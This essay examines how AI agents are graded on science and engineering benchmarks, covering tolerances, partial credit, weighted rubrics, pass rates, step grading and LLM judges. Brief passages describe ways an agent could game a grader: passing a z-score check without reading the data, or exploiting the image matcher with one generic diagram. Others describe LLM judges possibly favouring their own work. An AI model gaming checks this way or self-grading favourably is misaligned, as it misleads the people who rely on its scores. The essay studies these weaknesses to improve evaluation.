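A program cannot easily grade a drawing. In *ChemLabs on ChemO*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark ChemO from the theory exam of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, where students have to draw molecules. Some models can produce drawings by writing code, but Xu and colleagues found that these drawings contained too many errors and were hard to check automatically, so they rewrote the questions to have text answers.

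In one example, "Draw the structure of A" becomes a request for A's SMILES string, a standard way of writing a molecule as a line of text. The reference answer is CC(=O)CC, but an agent might write CCC(C)=O, which is the same molecule read from the other end. The grader therefore converts the agent's string into a network of atoms and bonds and checks whether it matches the reference network. It ignores the arrangement of the atoms in space if the exam question didn't ask about it.

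Another exam question asked students to circle a molecule's stereocentres and label each one R or S. A stereocentre is an atom whose attached groups can have either of two arrangements in space. The ChemO version gives the agent the molecule's SMILES string and has it number the carbon atoms from left to right, so the answer is the short list "C-1: R, C-6: S, C-7: R".

This list is much easier to grade than circles on a picture, but the question may no longer test quite the same skill. SMILES strings can mark stereocentres with @ signs, and the one Xu and colleagues publish elsewhere for this compound does. An agent given that string would only have to label the stereocentres, not find them. When Xu and colleagues supplied text versions of the pictures throughout the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 70.6 to 80.3 out of 100 (November 2025).

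ChemO follows the exam's marking scheme, which gives points for parts of an answer, so it is not a pure example of answer-only, all-or-nothing scoring. It also has an LLM judge rate each answer's similarity to the reference from 0 to 1. Similarity is a poor test of correctness, since two answers can be identical except for the one label that matters.

Designers can convert plots in a similar way. They can ask for the beam's bending moment at the wall, the middle and the free end (3,000, 1,500 and 0 N·m) instead of a diagram. This tests the calculation, but not whether the agent can draw a clear plot with the right labels.

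### The rule for numbers

For a numeric answer a, Ran and colleagues use this rule:

pass if min over accepted values e of |a − e|/|e| ≤ τ

The grader computes the relative error of the agent's answer against each accepted value e and compares the smallest error with the tolerance τ. If a problem asks for several quantities, all of them have to pass.

A problem may have several accepted values because conventions differ. If an agent treats upward as positive, it will give the beam's deflection as −2.5 mm. Compared with the reference value of 2.5 mm, this answer has an error of |−2.5 − 2.5|/2.5 = 2, or 200%. If the designers accept both values, the smallest error is zero and the answer passes. They should do this only when the problem doesn't specify which direction is positive. In the MarkovSim run with the wrong sign, accepting both signs would have hidden a real mistake.

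The rule doesn't work when the reference answer is zero, as it is for the bending moment at the free end of the beam, because it would mean dividing by zero. In that case, Ran and colleagues require |a| ≤ τ, so whether an answer passes can depend on its unit. A simulator might return 0.1 N·m at the free end, which is negligible beside 3,000 N·m at the wall. With τ = 0.05, the answer fails in newton-metres but passes in kilonewton-metres, where it is 0.0001. The designers therefore have to fix the unit and choose a limit that suits the quantity.

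One SpatialBench problem also has a reference answer of about zero. The agent must rescale measurements of gene activity, convert them to z-scores (the number of standard deviations above or below the mean) and report the average z-score for one gene. The grader accepts any answer within 0.05 of the reference. Z-scores average zero by definition, so an agent could pass without opening the data or after rescaling it incorrectly.

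### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance should be wide enough to accept answers from every sound method and narrow enough to reject mistakes. Workman and colleagues calibrated theirs by computing an answer with several valid analyses and measuring how much the results varied. They then set limits that accepted all of these results and tested the limits on deliberate mistakes, such as using the wrong gene.

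In one problem, the agent must remove cells in which the instrument detected very few RNA molecules and report how many cells remain. The reference answer is 1,374,915, and the grader accepts answers within 50 cells of it, a difference of less than 0.004%. Workman and colleagues chose this limit to allow for small differences in filtering, such as whether cells with exactly 10 molecules are removed, and to reject a filter that removes 40% of the cells.

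The limit may be too strict. In the published version of the task, the agent must remove cells with very low counts but is given no cut-off. For a similar filter, based on the number of genes detected in each cell, Workman and colleagues consider cut-offs from 5 to 20 reasonable for some types of data. In a set of 1.4 million cells, moving the cut-off within that range could easily change the result by more than 50. Some failures on the quality-control problems, which include this one, may therefore reflect a different but defensible choice. In the basic harness, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed only 21.7% of these problems.

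Lei and colleagues allow a much larger error of 10% for the simulations in MarkovSim. The reference answers came from particular programs, element types and meshes, and a sound simulation that uses different ones can be several percent off the reference answer. With this tolerance, 16 of the 18 runs passed (October 2026). The other two were the run with the wrong sign and one that ended without a result. Based on the published errors, only 12 would have passed at 5%, and eight at 2%.

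Three of the runs that passed were on a tapered cantilever bending under its own weight, with errors of 7.1%, 7.0% and 7.8%. Errors this consistent probably have a common cause. The cantilever problem came from FEABench, which was built around COMSOL, and the agent used Abaqus, so differences between the two programs or their meshes may explain the errors. The grader could not distinguish such differences from a modelling mistake that the agent repeated in each run.

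For textbook calculations, the tolerance can matter much less. Ran and colleagues regraded six models' answers to 670 atmospheric science problems, raising the tolerance from 5% to 20%. Scores rose by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, because most wrong answers were far from the reference.

The beam problem falls between these cases. Here are the results for the agent that misread the length as 2.05 m:

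| Result | Error | 2% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum bending stress | 2.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| End deflection | 7.7% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Factor of safety | 2.4% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Whole task, if all three must pass | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The deflection fails the 5% tolerance because it varies with the cube of the length, so a 2.5% error in length becomes a 7.7% error in deflection. The stress is proportional to the length, so it would pass with a length reading of up to 2.10 m, while the deflection would pass only up to about 2.03 m. Using the same tolerance for both therefore allows about a third as much error in the length reading for the deflection as for the stress.

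A 10% tolerance would not separate sound simulations from real errors here, although Lei and colleagues report that in their experience it does so cleanly. The misread drawing makes the deflection wrong by 7.7%, almost the same as the 7.8% error they accepted for the tapered cantilever.

Workman and colleagues' calibration method suggests a tighter limit for the beam. The standard formula gives a deflection of 2.500 mm, and a simulation that includes shear gives about 2.505 mm, a difference of 0.2%. A 1% tolerance would accept both and reject all three results of the misreading. But it would also reject a correct safety factor of 13.3 if an engineer rounded it to 13, an error of 2.5%. A 1% tolerance would be fair only if the problem specified three significant figures.

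## The case for giving credit to incomplete work

If every result on the beam problem has to be right, an agent that misreads one length scores zero, the same as an agent that returns nothing. An engineer would treat the two very differently, because the first needs only one correction. This is the main argument for giving incomplete or partly correct work a score between zero and full marks. All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress on long tasks.

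### What an all-or-nothing score hides

SciAgentBench has about 4.4 sub-questions per task. Suppose an agent answers each one correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent of one another. The share of tasks with everything correct is then:

0.8^4.38 = 0.38

The agent is right four times out of five but fails 62% of the tasks. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy and for a longer task.

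| Sub-questions answered correctly | Task success rate, 4.4 sub-questions | Task success rate, 15 sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.003% |
| 60% | 11% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 38% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 63% | 21% |

If a task counts as solved only when all 15 of its sub-questions are answered correctly, an agent could improve from 60% to 80% accuracy on each sub-question and still fail nearly every task. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, it would go from about zero successes to three or four, a change small enough to be mistaken for luck.

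Real errors cluster because one misread drawing can spoil several results at once, so more tasks are wholly right or wholly wrong than if errors were independent. A task success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many sub-questions an agent got right. GPT-5 solved 41.3% of the SciAgentBench tasks with tools. That rate is consistent with answering roughly 41% of all sub-questions correctly, if it got nothing right in the tasks it failed, or about 87%, if it made a single error in each of them.

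The simplest partial score is the fraction of sub-questions answered correctly. With a 5% tolerance, the agent that read the beam's length as 2.05 m fails only on the deflection, so it scores 2/3 under this scheme and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

The score of 2/3 depends on how the designers divided the task. The factor of safety follows directly from the stress, so an agent that gets the stress right nearly always gets both marks. Without the factor-of-safety sub-question, the same work would score 1/2. Scoring by the fraction of sub-questions answered correctly gives the most weight to whatever the designers asked about most often, which may not be the most important part of the problem.

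### Bands by size of error

Another scheme gives more credit the closer an answer is to the reference. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 3,392 problems about wireless networks. A number within 1% of the reference earns full marks, one within 5% earns 0.9, and one within 10% earns 0.7. Anything further away earns nothing.

Under these bands, the agent that misread the beam drawing earns 0.9 for the stress, 0.7 for the deflection and 0.9 for the factor of safety, an average of 0.83. That is more than the 2/3 from counting sub-questions, because the deflection now gets some credit for being close. A small difference in error can still change the score sharply, and the largest drop is now at 10%, where credit falls from 0.7 to zero. If the agent had read the length as 2.06 m, its deflection would be 9.3% too high and would earn 0.7. At 2.07 m, the error would be 10.9%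 and the deflection would earn nothing.

Tong and colleagues also give zero to any answer that confuses units or orders of magnitude, however close the digits are. Radio engineers often state power in dBm, relative to a milliwatt, or in dBW, relative to a watt. Mistaking one for the other changes the power by a factor of 1,000. An answer of "30 dBm" where the reference is "30 dB" also gets zero, because the first is a power of 1 W and the second is a ratio.

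This penalty changes a score only when the number is within 10% of the reference but the unit is wrong, because an answer that is off by a factor of 1,000 already falls outside that range. The score also gives zero both to an answer that is 11% off and to one that could shut down a network. To separate such cases, Tong and colleagues sorted the errors by type and found that 23% of GPT-4o's were mistakes of unit or magnitude. Their test for magnitude compares the exponents of the two numbers, so applied literally, it would reject 9.99 when the reference is 10.0.

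Using bands instead of exact matching changed the results substantially. Under exact matching, with a tolerance of 0.1%, GPT-4o scored 51.8% without tools, and Tong and colleagues' tool-using agent scored 79.1%. With the bands, they scored 68.0% and 84.6%, so the gap shrank from 27 points to 17. ADAS, a method that designs agents automatically, went from 0.3 points ahead of plain GPT-4o under exact matching to 5.7 points behind it with the bands. These scores illustrate the effect of the scoring rule, but they are weak evidence about current agents because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

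Tong and colleagues weight each result when a problem has several. In one type of task, the agent reads a customer's request, calls a tool to find the signal quality at the customer's position and allocates network capacity. The type of service counts for 25% of the score, the signal quality for 15%, the bandwidth for 35% and the data rate for 25%. They chose the weights using engineering judgment. They originally gave signal quality 25%, but lowered it after a pilot in which that part of the score depended mostly on whether a model had called the tool.

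GPT-4o had no access to this tool, and models without it earned less than 5% of the marks for signal quality because they had to guess it. GPT-4o still scored 72.5% on these tasks. From that score alone, a reader might think the model was nearly ready to manage a network, even though it was guessing the signal quality. The score is also hard to explain, because even if GPT-4o earned full marks for service type and bandwidth, it must have earned about 47% of the marks for data rate, and the correct data rate depends on the signal quality.

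### Graded levels

Some answers are judgments that cannot be compared with a number. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 756 questions of this kind, each with evidence from a real chemistry or materials laboratory, such as a photograph or a spectrum. The models had no tools, but the same scoring would work for agents that do. For every question, experts wrote sample answers at four levels.

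| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 3 | Makes the right judgment, explains the cause and recommends the necessary action |
| 2 | Makes the right judgment but omits key evidence, a check, the cause or the remedy |
| 1 | Notes something relevant or suggests a sensible direction, without reaching the right judgment |
| 0 | Makes the wrong judgment, contradicts the evidence, is irrelevant or proposes something unsafe |

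In one question, the model had to say how to sample a mixture of solid and liquid for chemical analysis. The right method was to take some of both while stirring, then dissolve the sample in methanol. One model suggested filtering or spinning the mixture and analysing only the clear liquid. Chemists often do this, but here it would leave out the solid that the sample was supposed to include. A grader looking for familiar laboratory steps might reward the answer, but these levels base credit on what the particular situation requires.

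Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer, and the final score is the average of their scores. They could award half points, for example 2.5 for an answer that fully met level 2 and partly met level 3. Two experts rescored about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and their average for each category of question was within 1.4 points of the judges'. This is better evidence for the overall results than for any single score, because averages can agree even when the scores for individual answers differ.

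The models scored between 28.8% (Intern-S1-Pro) and 45.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). On 100 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, while five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%.

An average of levels is hard to interpret because the steps between them are not equal. Moving from 1 to 2 means reaching the right judgment, while moving from 2 to 3 means explaining it more fully, yet each step adds the same amount to the score. A model that gave perfect answers to half the questions and useless ones to the rest would average 50%, as would a model that scored 1.5 every time and never fully reached the right judgment. A laboratory could get some use from the first model if it could tell the good answers from the bad, but hardly any from the second.

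### Weighted rubrics

A rubric splits the work into many small, weighted criteria, each marked as met or not met. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use rubrics for about half of *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*), a benchmark that Google published in October 2026. Its 85 tasks cover mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering, and each asks for the kind of finished work that an engineering firm would bill to a client. The agent has to find what it needs among an average of 61 project files, some of them out of date.

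Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. In one, a colleague asks the agent to check a cost estimate against drainage drawings before the estimate goes to an outside broker. The agent must correct the quantities, calculate a new subtotal and put everything in a memo. In the rubric, stating the subtotal as $1,303,717.70 has a weight of 10, while points of presentation have a weight of 1. The 44 tasks have 941 criteria, or about 21 each. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the agent's files and marks each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

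Weights let designers count some criteria more than others, which a plain fraction of correct sub-questions does not. But even a large weight can't make a criterion essential. If a rubric gave the subtotal a weight of 10 and ten other criteria a weight of 1 each, a memo with only the subtotal wrong would score 50%, even though the client could not use it.

Han and colleagues point out a second weakness. A rubric of this kind gives two wiring plans the same score if both meet every criterion, even though one can cost over 20% more to install. Han and colleagues therefore score most of the other tasks differently.

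### When the parts do not add up

Partial credit assumes that work becomes closer to usable as it meets more of the requirements, which is often false in engineering. Leiphone's *91% ≈ 0%？*, a November 2026 article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the example of a cable tray that runs through a sprinkler pipe. Nobody can build the design, even if the cable sizes and voltage calculations are all correct. Moving the tray may lengthen the cables, which increases the voltage drop, and the agent may then have to choose thicker cables. A design that meets 91% of its requirements can therefore have much more than 9% of the work left.

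PLE tries to allow for this in its other 41 tasks. Engineers wrote the briefs for these, and an AI agent then assembled the project files and wrote a grading program. A separate agent attempted each task, usually three times. If its average score was too high, the first agent made the task harder. Engineers checked the finished tasks and made some of them harder still. For 37 of the 41, Han and colleagues score each item that the agent has to deliver with this formula:

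s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here p is the fraction of the constraints that the design meets, including both hard constraints, which are requirements of safety or feasibility, and soft ones, such as conventions for documents. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ measures the quality of the design, usually its cost, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a task is the average of s over its items.

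To find O′ when the goal is a low cost, the grader first divides a lower bound on the cost of any acceptable design by the cost of the agent's design:

O = c_bound/c

It then compares the result with O_naive, the value of O for a design that meets the constraints but that nobody has tried to make cheaper:

O′ = (O − O_naive)/(1 − O_naive)

Any result below 0 counts as 0. If the lower bound is $100,000 and the naive design costs $125,000, O_naive is 0.8. A design that costs about $111,100 has an O of 0.9, which is halfway between 0.8 and 1, so its O′ is 0.5.

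Three cases show what the formula rewards.

| Design | p | G | O′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 91% of constraints but fails a hard one | 0.91 | 0 | Any value | 0.364 |
| Meets all constraints at the cost of the naive design | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Meets all constraints, halfway to the cost bound | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

G stops an agent from earning marks for a design that is cheap because it is unsafe. It also makes the score depend on which constraints a design fails. If the design in the first row had failed only soft constraints and had an O′ of 0.5, it would have scored 0.664 instead of 0.364.

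The formula has a weakness, however. In the first two rows, an unsafe design scores only 0.036 less than a safe one that meets every requirement. With 30 constraints, about the average for these tasks, a design that failed one hard constraint would score 0.387, compared with 0.40 for the safe design. Leiphone's headline equates 91% with 0%, but the formula only withholds the reward for quality from an unsafe design. The design keeps nearly all the credit that a safe one can earn without that reward.

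The remaining four tasks have their own, stricter graders. In two, the agent must route cables, pipes and sprinklers through a building, and any serious clash means a score of zero. In the other two, which concern site layout, a design that could not be built scores at most 50%.

### Results on Physical-Engineering's Last Exam

Han and colleagues tested 14 models in up to seven publicly available harnesses, three times per task. Across all 85 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness had the best mean score, 50.6%, and the second-best model, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, had 48.3%.

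Leiphone also reports the number 48.3%, but as the score of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on the 56 tasks that Google is keeping private. If that score comes from the same runs as the 50.6%, Claude must have scored about 55% on the 29 tasks chosen for public release. The public tasks are therefore probably easier, so a new agent's score on them may look too high when compared with the 50.6%.

An agent can average 50.6% without finishing half of the tasks. On the tasks that engineers and AI agents wrote together, Claude's designs met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the designs met every hard constraint. This gap is not surprising, because a design with a 91% chance of meeting each of nine independent constraints has only a 43% chance of meeting all nine. The task success rate in SciAgentBench is much lower than the accuracy on sub-questions for the same reason.

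These figures also show roughly how much of the score is credit for unusable work. Claude averaged 48.0% on the 41 jointly written tasks, and meeting 91% of the constraints is worth 36.4 points, about three quarters of that. If items that failed a hard constraint earned nothing, the average would fall to roughly 28%. This is only an estimate because four of the tasks do not use the formula, but it suggests that the rule for failed designs matters more than the differences between the leading models.

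Scores for single tasks varied widely from run to run. When Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the same task three times in the same harness, its best and worst scores differed by 15.4 points on average, and by at least 30 points in more than a sixth of cases. The formula probably contributes, because a design that just meets its last hard constraint gains all the marks for quality at once, so a small change in the work can cause a large change in the score. Averages over all 85 tasks were much steadier, at 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% for the three runs in Claude Code.

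Because Claude Opus 5.5 was both the leading agent and the judge for the rubrics, Han and colleagues had other models regrade its work. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same work again, it gave the same verdict on 98.7% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5 agreed with that second grading on 95.8% of the criteria and Gemini 4 Argon on 95.5%. Their scores were 3.3 and 1.3 points higher, respectively, than those from the second grading. Claude Code remained the best harness for Claude Opus 5.5 under every judge.

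Judges may favour their own work. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced Claude as judge on the 44 tasks with rubrics, Gemini's score as an agent rose by 3.6 points and Claude's by 1.3. The difference between these gains amounts to about 1.2 points over the whole benchmark, so it could explain part of Claude's 2.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, but probably not all of it.

### A strict alternative

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Executable Models*, gives no credit for incomplete work. The 232 tasks use Modelica, a language in which engineers describe physical systems as equations that a program then solves over time. A Modelica model can run without error and still describe the wrong physics, so Wang requires each submission to pass every check that applies to it. It must have the right form and respect the limits of the task, the Modelica software must accept it, the simulation must finish, and the simulated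 system must behave as the brief requires.

The tasks involve repairing faulty models, building new ones and tuning the parameters of existing ones. With Claude Sonnet 5, Wang's own harness, Pufibara, passed 202 tasks and Claude Code passed 187. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, Pufibara passed 202 and Claude Code passed 185. Each harness attempted each task once with each language model.

Wang also found that, among the 38 hardest tasks that asked for a new model, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 submitted 21 models that ran but behaved wrongly, while Pufibara submitted four. The difference in passes was much smaller. Pufibara passed 32 of all 50 tasks of this type, and Claude Code passed 26. Most of Claude Code's 24 failures were models that looked finished, while many of Pufibara's 18 may never have run or may never have been submitted.

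For this kind of work, the strict rule is better than partial credit. If each of the five checks were worth a fifth of the marks, a model that ran but behaved wrongly would score 0.8, and Claude Code's score on the 50 tasks would rise from 52% to at least 86%. Yet a model that runs but gives wrong results can do more harm than one that fails to start, because nothing warns the engineer who uses it.

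The 132 repair tasks have no check on behaviour, so a repaired model passes if it keeps the required form and runs. Pufibara passed 131 of them with Claude Sonnet 5, but some of these repairs may be physically wrong.

### Reporting both

A grader has to check the parts of a solution before it can decide whether everything is correct, so a benchmark can report both a partial score and a pass rate with little extra effort. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 26 tasks in which agents design optical components and circuits for chips. In 16 tasks, the agent develops its own design, such as a bend that carries light around a corner with little loss. In the other ten, it tries to reproduce a device from a published paper.

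They report the share of designs that are valid, meaning that they run and respect all physical and manufacturing limits. The pass rate is the share that are valid and also reach every performance target, with a 5% tolerance. The mean score measures how good the valid designs are:

S = 1/(1 + J/c)

J is a quantity that the agent must minimize, such as the loss of light, and c is a reference value for it. A design whose J equals c scores 0.5, and one whose J is half of c scores 0.67. Invalid designs score zero. A mean score of 50% here doesn't mean that the agent met half of the requirements, so it can't be compared with a score of 50% on PLE.

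The three leading models, tested in November 2026, had the same pass rate.

| Model | Mean score, all 26 tasks | Pass rate, all 26 tasks | Valid, of 16 new designs | Passed, of 16 new designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 19.2% | 16 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.7 | 19.2% | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.5 | 19.2% | 14 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs every time and often good ones, but rarely one that met its full specification. It scored at least 0.5 on nine of the 16 new designs, and at least seven of those nine missed a target. Both measures are needed to show this, because the three models would seem equally good from the pass rate alone, and GPT-6 Astra would seem well ahead and close to the reference standard from the mean score alone.

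The pass rate is also too coarse to separate models on a benchmark this small, since one more success out of 26 raises it by 3.8 points. Gemini 4 Argon passed only one task fewer than GPT-6 Astra, although its mean score was 25.2. Mean scores use more of the information in each attempt, but they are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's mean score extends about nine points either way, and Momeni and colleagues ran most of the models only once per task.

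Reporting both a partial-credit score and a pass rate resolves much of the dispute, and benchmarks have little reason not to do it. If Shen and colleagues kept the agents' answers, they could add the fraction of correct sub-questions to their SciAgentBench results without rerunning any agent. Someone would still have to choose the weights for a partial score, and readers would still tend to remember a single number. For PLE, that number is the mean score of about 50%, although 41.3% is a better guide to how often the leading agent's designs were safe and feasible.

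The partial score is more useful to a developer comparing two versions of an agent that fails most tasks, because it can show an improvement before the pass rate changes. A firm deciding whether to rely on an agent's designs should consider the pass rate first. It would also want to know how long an engineer would need to repair the failed designs, which neither number measures.

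## The case for grading the steps

A partial score shows how much of a task an agent got right, but not why it got the rest wrong. On the beam problem, the agent that misread the length scores 2/3 with a 5% tolerance. Another agent might read the drawing correctly but calculate the deflection with PL³/(48EI), the formula for a beam supported at both ends and loaded in the middle. Its deflection of 0.16 mm would be 16 times too small, and it would also score 2/3. The two agents need different fixes, and an engineer would have more reason to distrust the one that chose the wrong formula.

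Researchers who favour grading the steps score the reasoning or tool calls separately from the final answer. A step score can show where a run went wrong and distinguish agents whose answers are equally good. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on the GTA benchmark. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both scored about 53% for their answers, but when a tool was unavailable, GPT-4.1 switched to a sensible alternative 80.6% of the time and o3-mini only 62.5% of the time. Some of this gap may be luck. The four judges' scores for o3-mini are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that they are based on only about 22 failed calls.

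### Comparing a run with a reference path

The simplest comparison only counts steps. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, comes from research on robot navigation, where it rewards a robot for reaching its goal by a short route. Over N tasks, it is:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S·L/max(P, L)

For each task, S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, L is the number of steps in the reference path, and P is the number of steps the agent took. If the reference path has 6 steps, a correct run of 12 steps scores 1 × 6/12 = 0.5. Correct runs of 6 and 4 steps both score 1, because the denominator is the larger of P and L. A run with a wrong answer scores 0, whatever its length.

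SPL needs no judge, but it doesn't take into account what the steps contain, so it cannot show where a run went wrong. It also penalizes useful checks. The reference path for the beam has a single tool call, so an agent that made a second call to check the deflection would score 0.5, half the score of an agent that stopped after the first. The score also depends on how an agent divides its work into calls, since three formulas count as one call in a single program but as three calls in separate programs.

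*Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates what an agent does during the run. In each of its 418 tasks, the agent has to work on an image, for example by cropping or rotating it, and may also have to search the web. Annotators recorded how a person solves each task and marked more than 2,000 checkpoints, or about five per task. Each checkpoint is an intermediate result that a grader can verify.

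According to its project page, *Agentic-MME* divides its checkpoints into two groups. The "S-axis" checkpoints cover the search for information, including the agent's strategy, the material it retrieved and its intermediate answers. The "V-axis" checkpoints test whether the agent used its visual tools correctly and whether the resulting image shows the necessary evidence. An agent that crops the wrong part of a photograph and then guesses the right answer would fail that last test.

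The same idea would work on a large engineering drawing. One checkpoint could require a crop that contains the beam's length, and another could require the value 2.0 m. An agent that cropped the right area but read 2.05 m would pass the first checkpoint and fail the second, so a developer would know it had found the dimension but misread it.

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall accuracy in April 2026, with 56.3% of its final answers correct. For the hardest tasks, in which the agent has to alternate between image work and web search, the study's abstract gives 23.0% and the project page gives 33.3%. Flecto's *Agentic-MME* (2026), an automated summary of the study, puts these tasks at 19.4% of the total, which is 81 tasks. The higher figure is probably right, because 27 correct answers out of 81 is 33.3%, and no whole number of correct answers gives 23.0%. The summary also reports that people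 solved 93.8% of all the tasks and that, based on the step scores, open models were weak mainly in search and planning.

Annotating in such detail takes a lot of time. Wei and colleagues' annotators spent an average of more than ten hours on each task and over 4,000 hours in total, about two years of full-time work for one person. Ashraf and colleagues saved some of this labour on Agent-X by having a model draft the reference paths, which annotators then corrected. However, an agent built on a similar model may find it easier to match these paths. The paths have three steps on average, and even the best models in 2025 completed fewer than half of them successfully.

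A more basic difficulty is that checkpoints can penalise a valid alternative method, which Workman and colleagues wanted to avoid in SpatialBench. An agent that read the beam's length without cropping the drawing would miss a checkpoint, even though its work was sound.

### Several solutions, in words and pictures

One remedy is to store more than one reference path. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this in StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems, 111 of them in engineering. Models must show their work and may use both text and images. Experts prepared solutions with an average of four text steps and three image steps, and drew boxes around the parts of each image that matter. For 72 problems, they provided a second solution that takes a substantially different approach, and for 14 of these a third. The grader compares the model's work with each solution and keeps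 the highest score.

The grader compares text steps using the attention weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which indicate how strongly it links one word to another. For every word in a reference step, the grader finds the strongest link to any word in the evaluated model's step, then averages these values. It scores all pairs of steps this way, then looks for the best overall matching that keeps both sequences in order. Steps may go unmatched, so the evaluated model can leave out a trivial step, but it cannot get full credit for steps in the wrong order.

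For image steps, an image-recognition network describes the boxed region as a list of numbers. The grader computes similar lists for many patches of the model's pictures and takes the closest match. A model could exploit this by producing one generic diagram that resembles every step a little, so the grader applies a penalty:

image score = C × (1 − 0.2 × (1 − D))

C is the average quality of the matches. D is the number of different pictures among the best matches, divided by the number of image steps in the reference solution. If the reference solution has three image steps and one picture is the best match for all of them, D is 1/3 and the model loses 13% of its image score.

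The grader then averages the text and image scores, weighted by the number of text and image steps in the reference solution. Because a good solution may be organised differently from the reference, an LLM judge also checks what share of the key points appears anywhere in the work. The final step score is the root mean square of the weighted average and this share.

| Model (April 2026) | Correct text answers | Text-step score | Image-step score | Final step score |
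|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image | 33.2% | 57.7 | 61.8 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3% | 66.1 | 0 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% | 61.4 | 0 | 37.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produce only text, so they get zero for every image step. GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image therefore has by far the highest step score, although it gave fewer correct answers and its text steps matched the reference less closely. Its solutions averaged 68.8 when the answer was wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 42.9 when the answer was right. The researchers see the zeros as a real limitation of text-only models. That view is reasonable for the 14 problems that ask for a drawing, but an engineer who solves the beam problem without a sketch has not made a mistake. The score is more informative for comparing one model's solutions with each other. GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image averaged 78.4 when its answer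 was right, almost ten points more than when it was wrong.

A problem on deriving the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point shows the benefit of storing several reference solutions. One solution works out the contribution of each mass, while the other uses the inertia tensor, which describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image used the first method and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second, and both got the right answer. They scored 0.65 and 0.70, so neither lost many marks for its choice of method. But both scores were well below 1, which suggests that the grader also takes off marks for differences that do not matter.

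The other 211 problems still have only one reference solution each. Three experts scored 20 examples by counting how many reference steps the model had covered, in order, before the first gap, and the automatic scores mostly rose and fell with theirs. But because the experts used the same reference solutions, this check would not reveal whether the grader unfairly penalizes solutions that use other methods.

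### Judging each step on its merits

TRACE, a grading method by Kim and colleagues, uses no reference paths. It stores every tool call, with its input and result, in an "evidence bank", which an LLM judge uses to produce three scores.

The efficiency score applies only to runs with a correct answer. The judge picks out the smallest set of tool results from which the answer follows, and the score is the size of that set divided by the total number of results. If the agent needed four of its five calls, it scores 0.8. This score is fairer than SPL to an agent that takes many steps for good reason, but a second calculation that confirms the beam's deflection would still count as unnecessary.

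To detect hallucination, the judge checks at each step whether the agent's written thought follows from the evidence collected so far. The third score, adaptivity, gives the agent credit for recognising a tool failure and trying a sensible alternative in its next step.

To test the judge's reliability, Kim and colleagues built trajectories with known flaws. They took the reference paths from GTA and m&m's and had GPT-4o rearrange the calls into other valid orders. GPT-4o then inserted unnecessary calls, unsupported claims, or calls to fake tools that never work into some of them. Of the 761 trajectories based on GTA, 168 had no flaw, 171 had unnecessary steps, 251 had unsupported claims and 171 had a failed call. Because m&m's does not record the agent's thoughts, unnecessary steps were the only flaw inserted in the trajectories based on it, affecting 361 of 735. Three models, including GPT-4o,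 had to approve every trajectory.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the known labels on the GTA trajectories. The figures before the arrows are for the same model reading the full record without an evidence bank.

| Judge | Unnecessary steps | Unsupported claims | Response to failed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% → 94.6% | 89.7% → 95.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% → 94.2% | 94.4% → 95.4% | 98.0% → 97.0% |
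| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% → 90.0% | 89.0% → 96.0% | 98.2% → 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% → 70.5% | 89.6% → 93.8% | 79.0% → 85.3% |

The evidence bank helped most with unnecessary steps. On the m&m's trajectories, where the judge had to count the unnecessary steps exactly, the larger models matched the labels 86% to 89% of the time and gained at most two points from the bank.

These rates overstate how well a judge detects flaws, because it also gets credit for approving sound steps. In a five-step trajectory with one flawed step, a judge that approved every step would agree with 80% of the labels. The flaws that GPT-4o inserted may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, and the test has no category for a misread dimension or a wrong formula.

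TRACE handles changes of order well. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged efficient trajectories that differed only in the order of their tool calls, it gave them an average efficiency of 98.7 out of 100. With PIPA, an older method that checks whether each step is consistent with the one before, the average was 77.3. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the judge is as fair to an agent that uses a different method.

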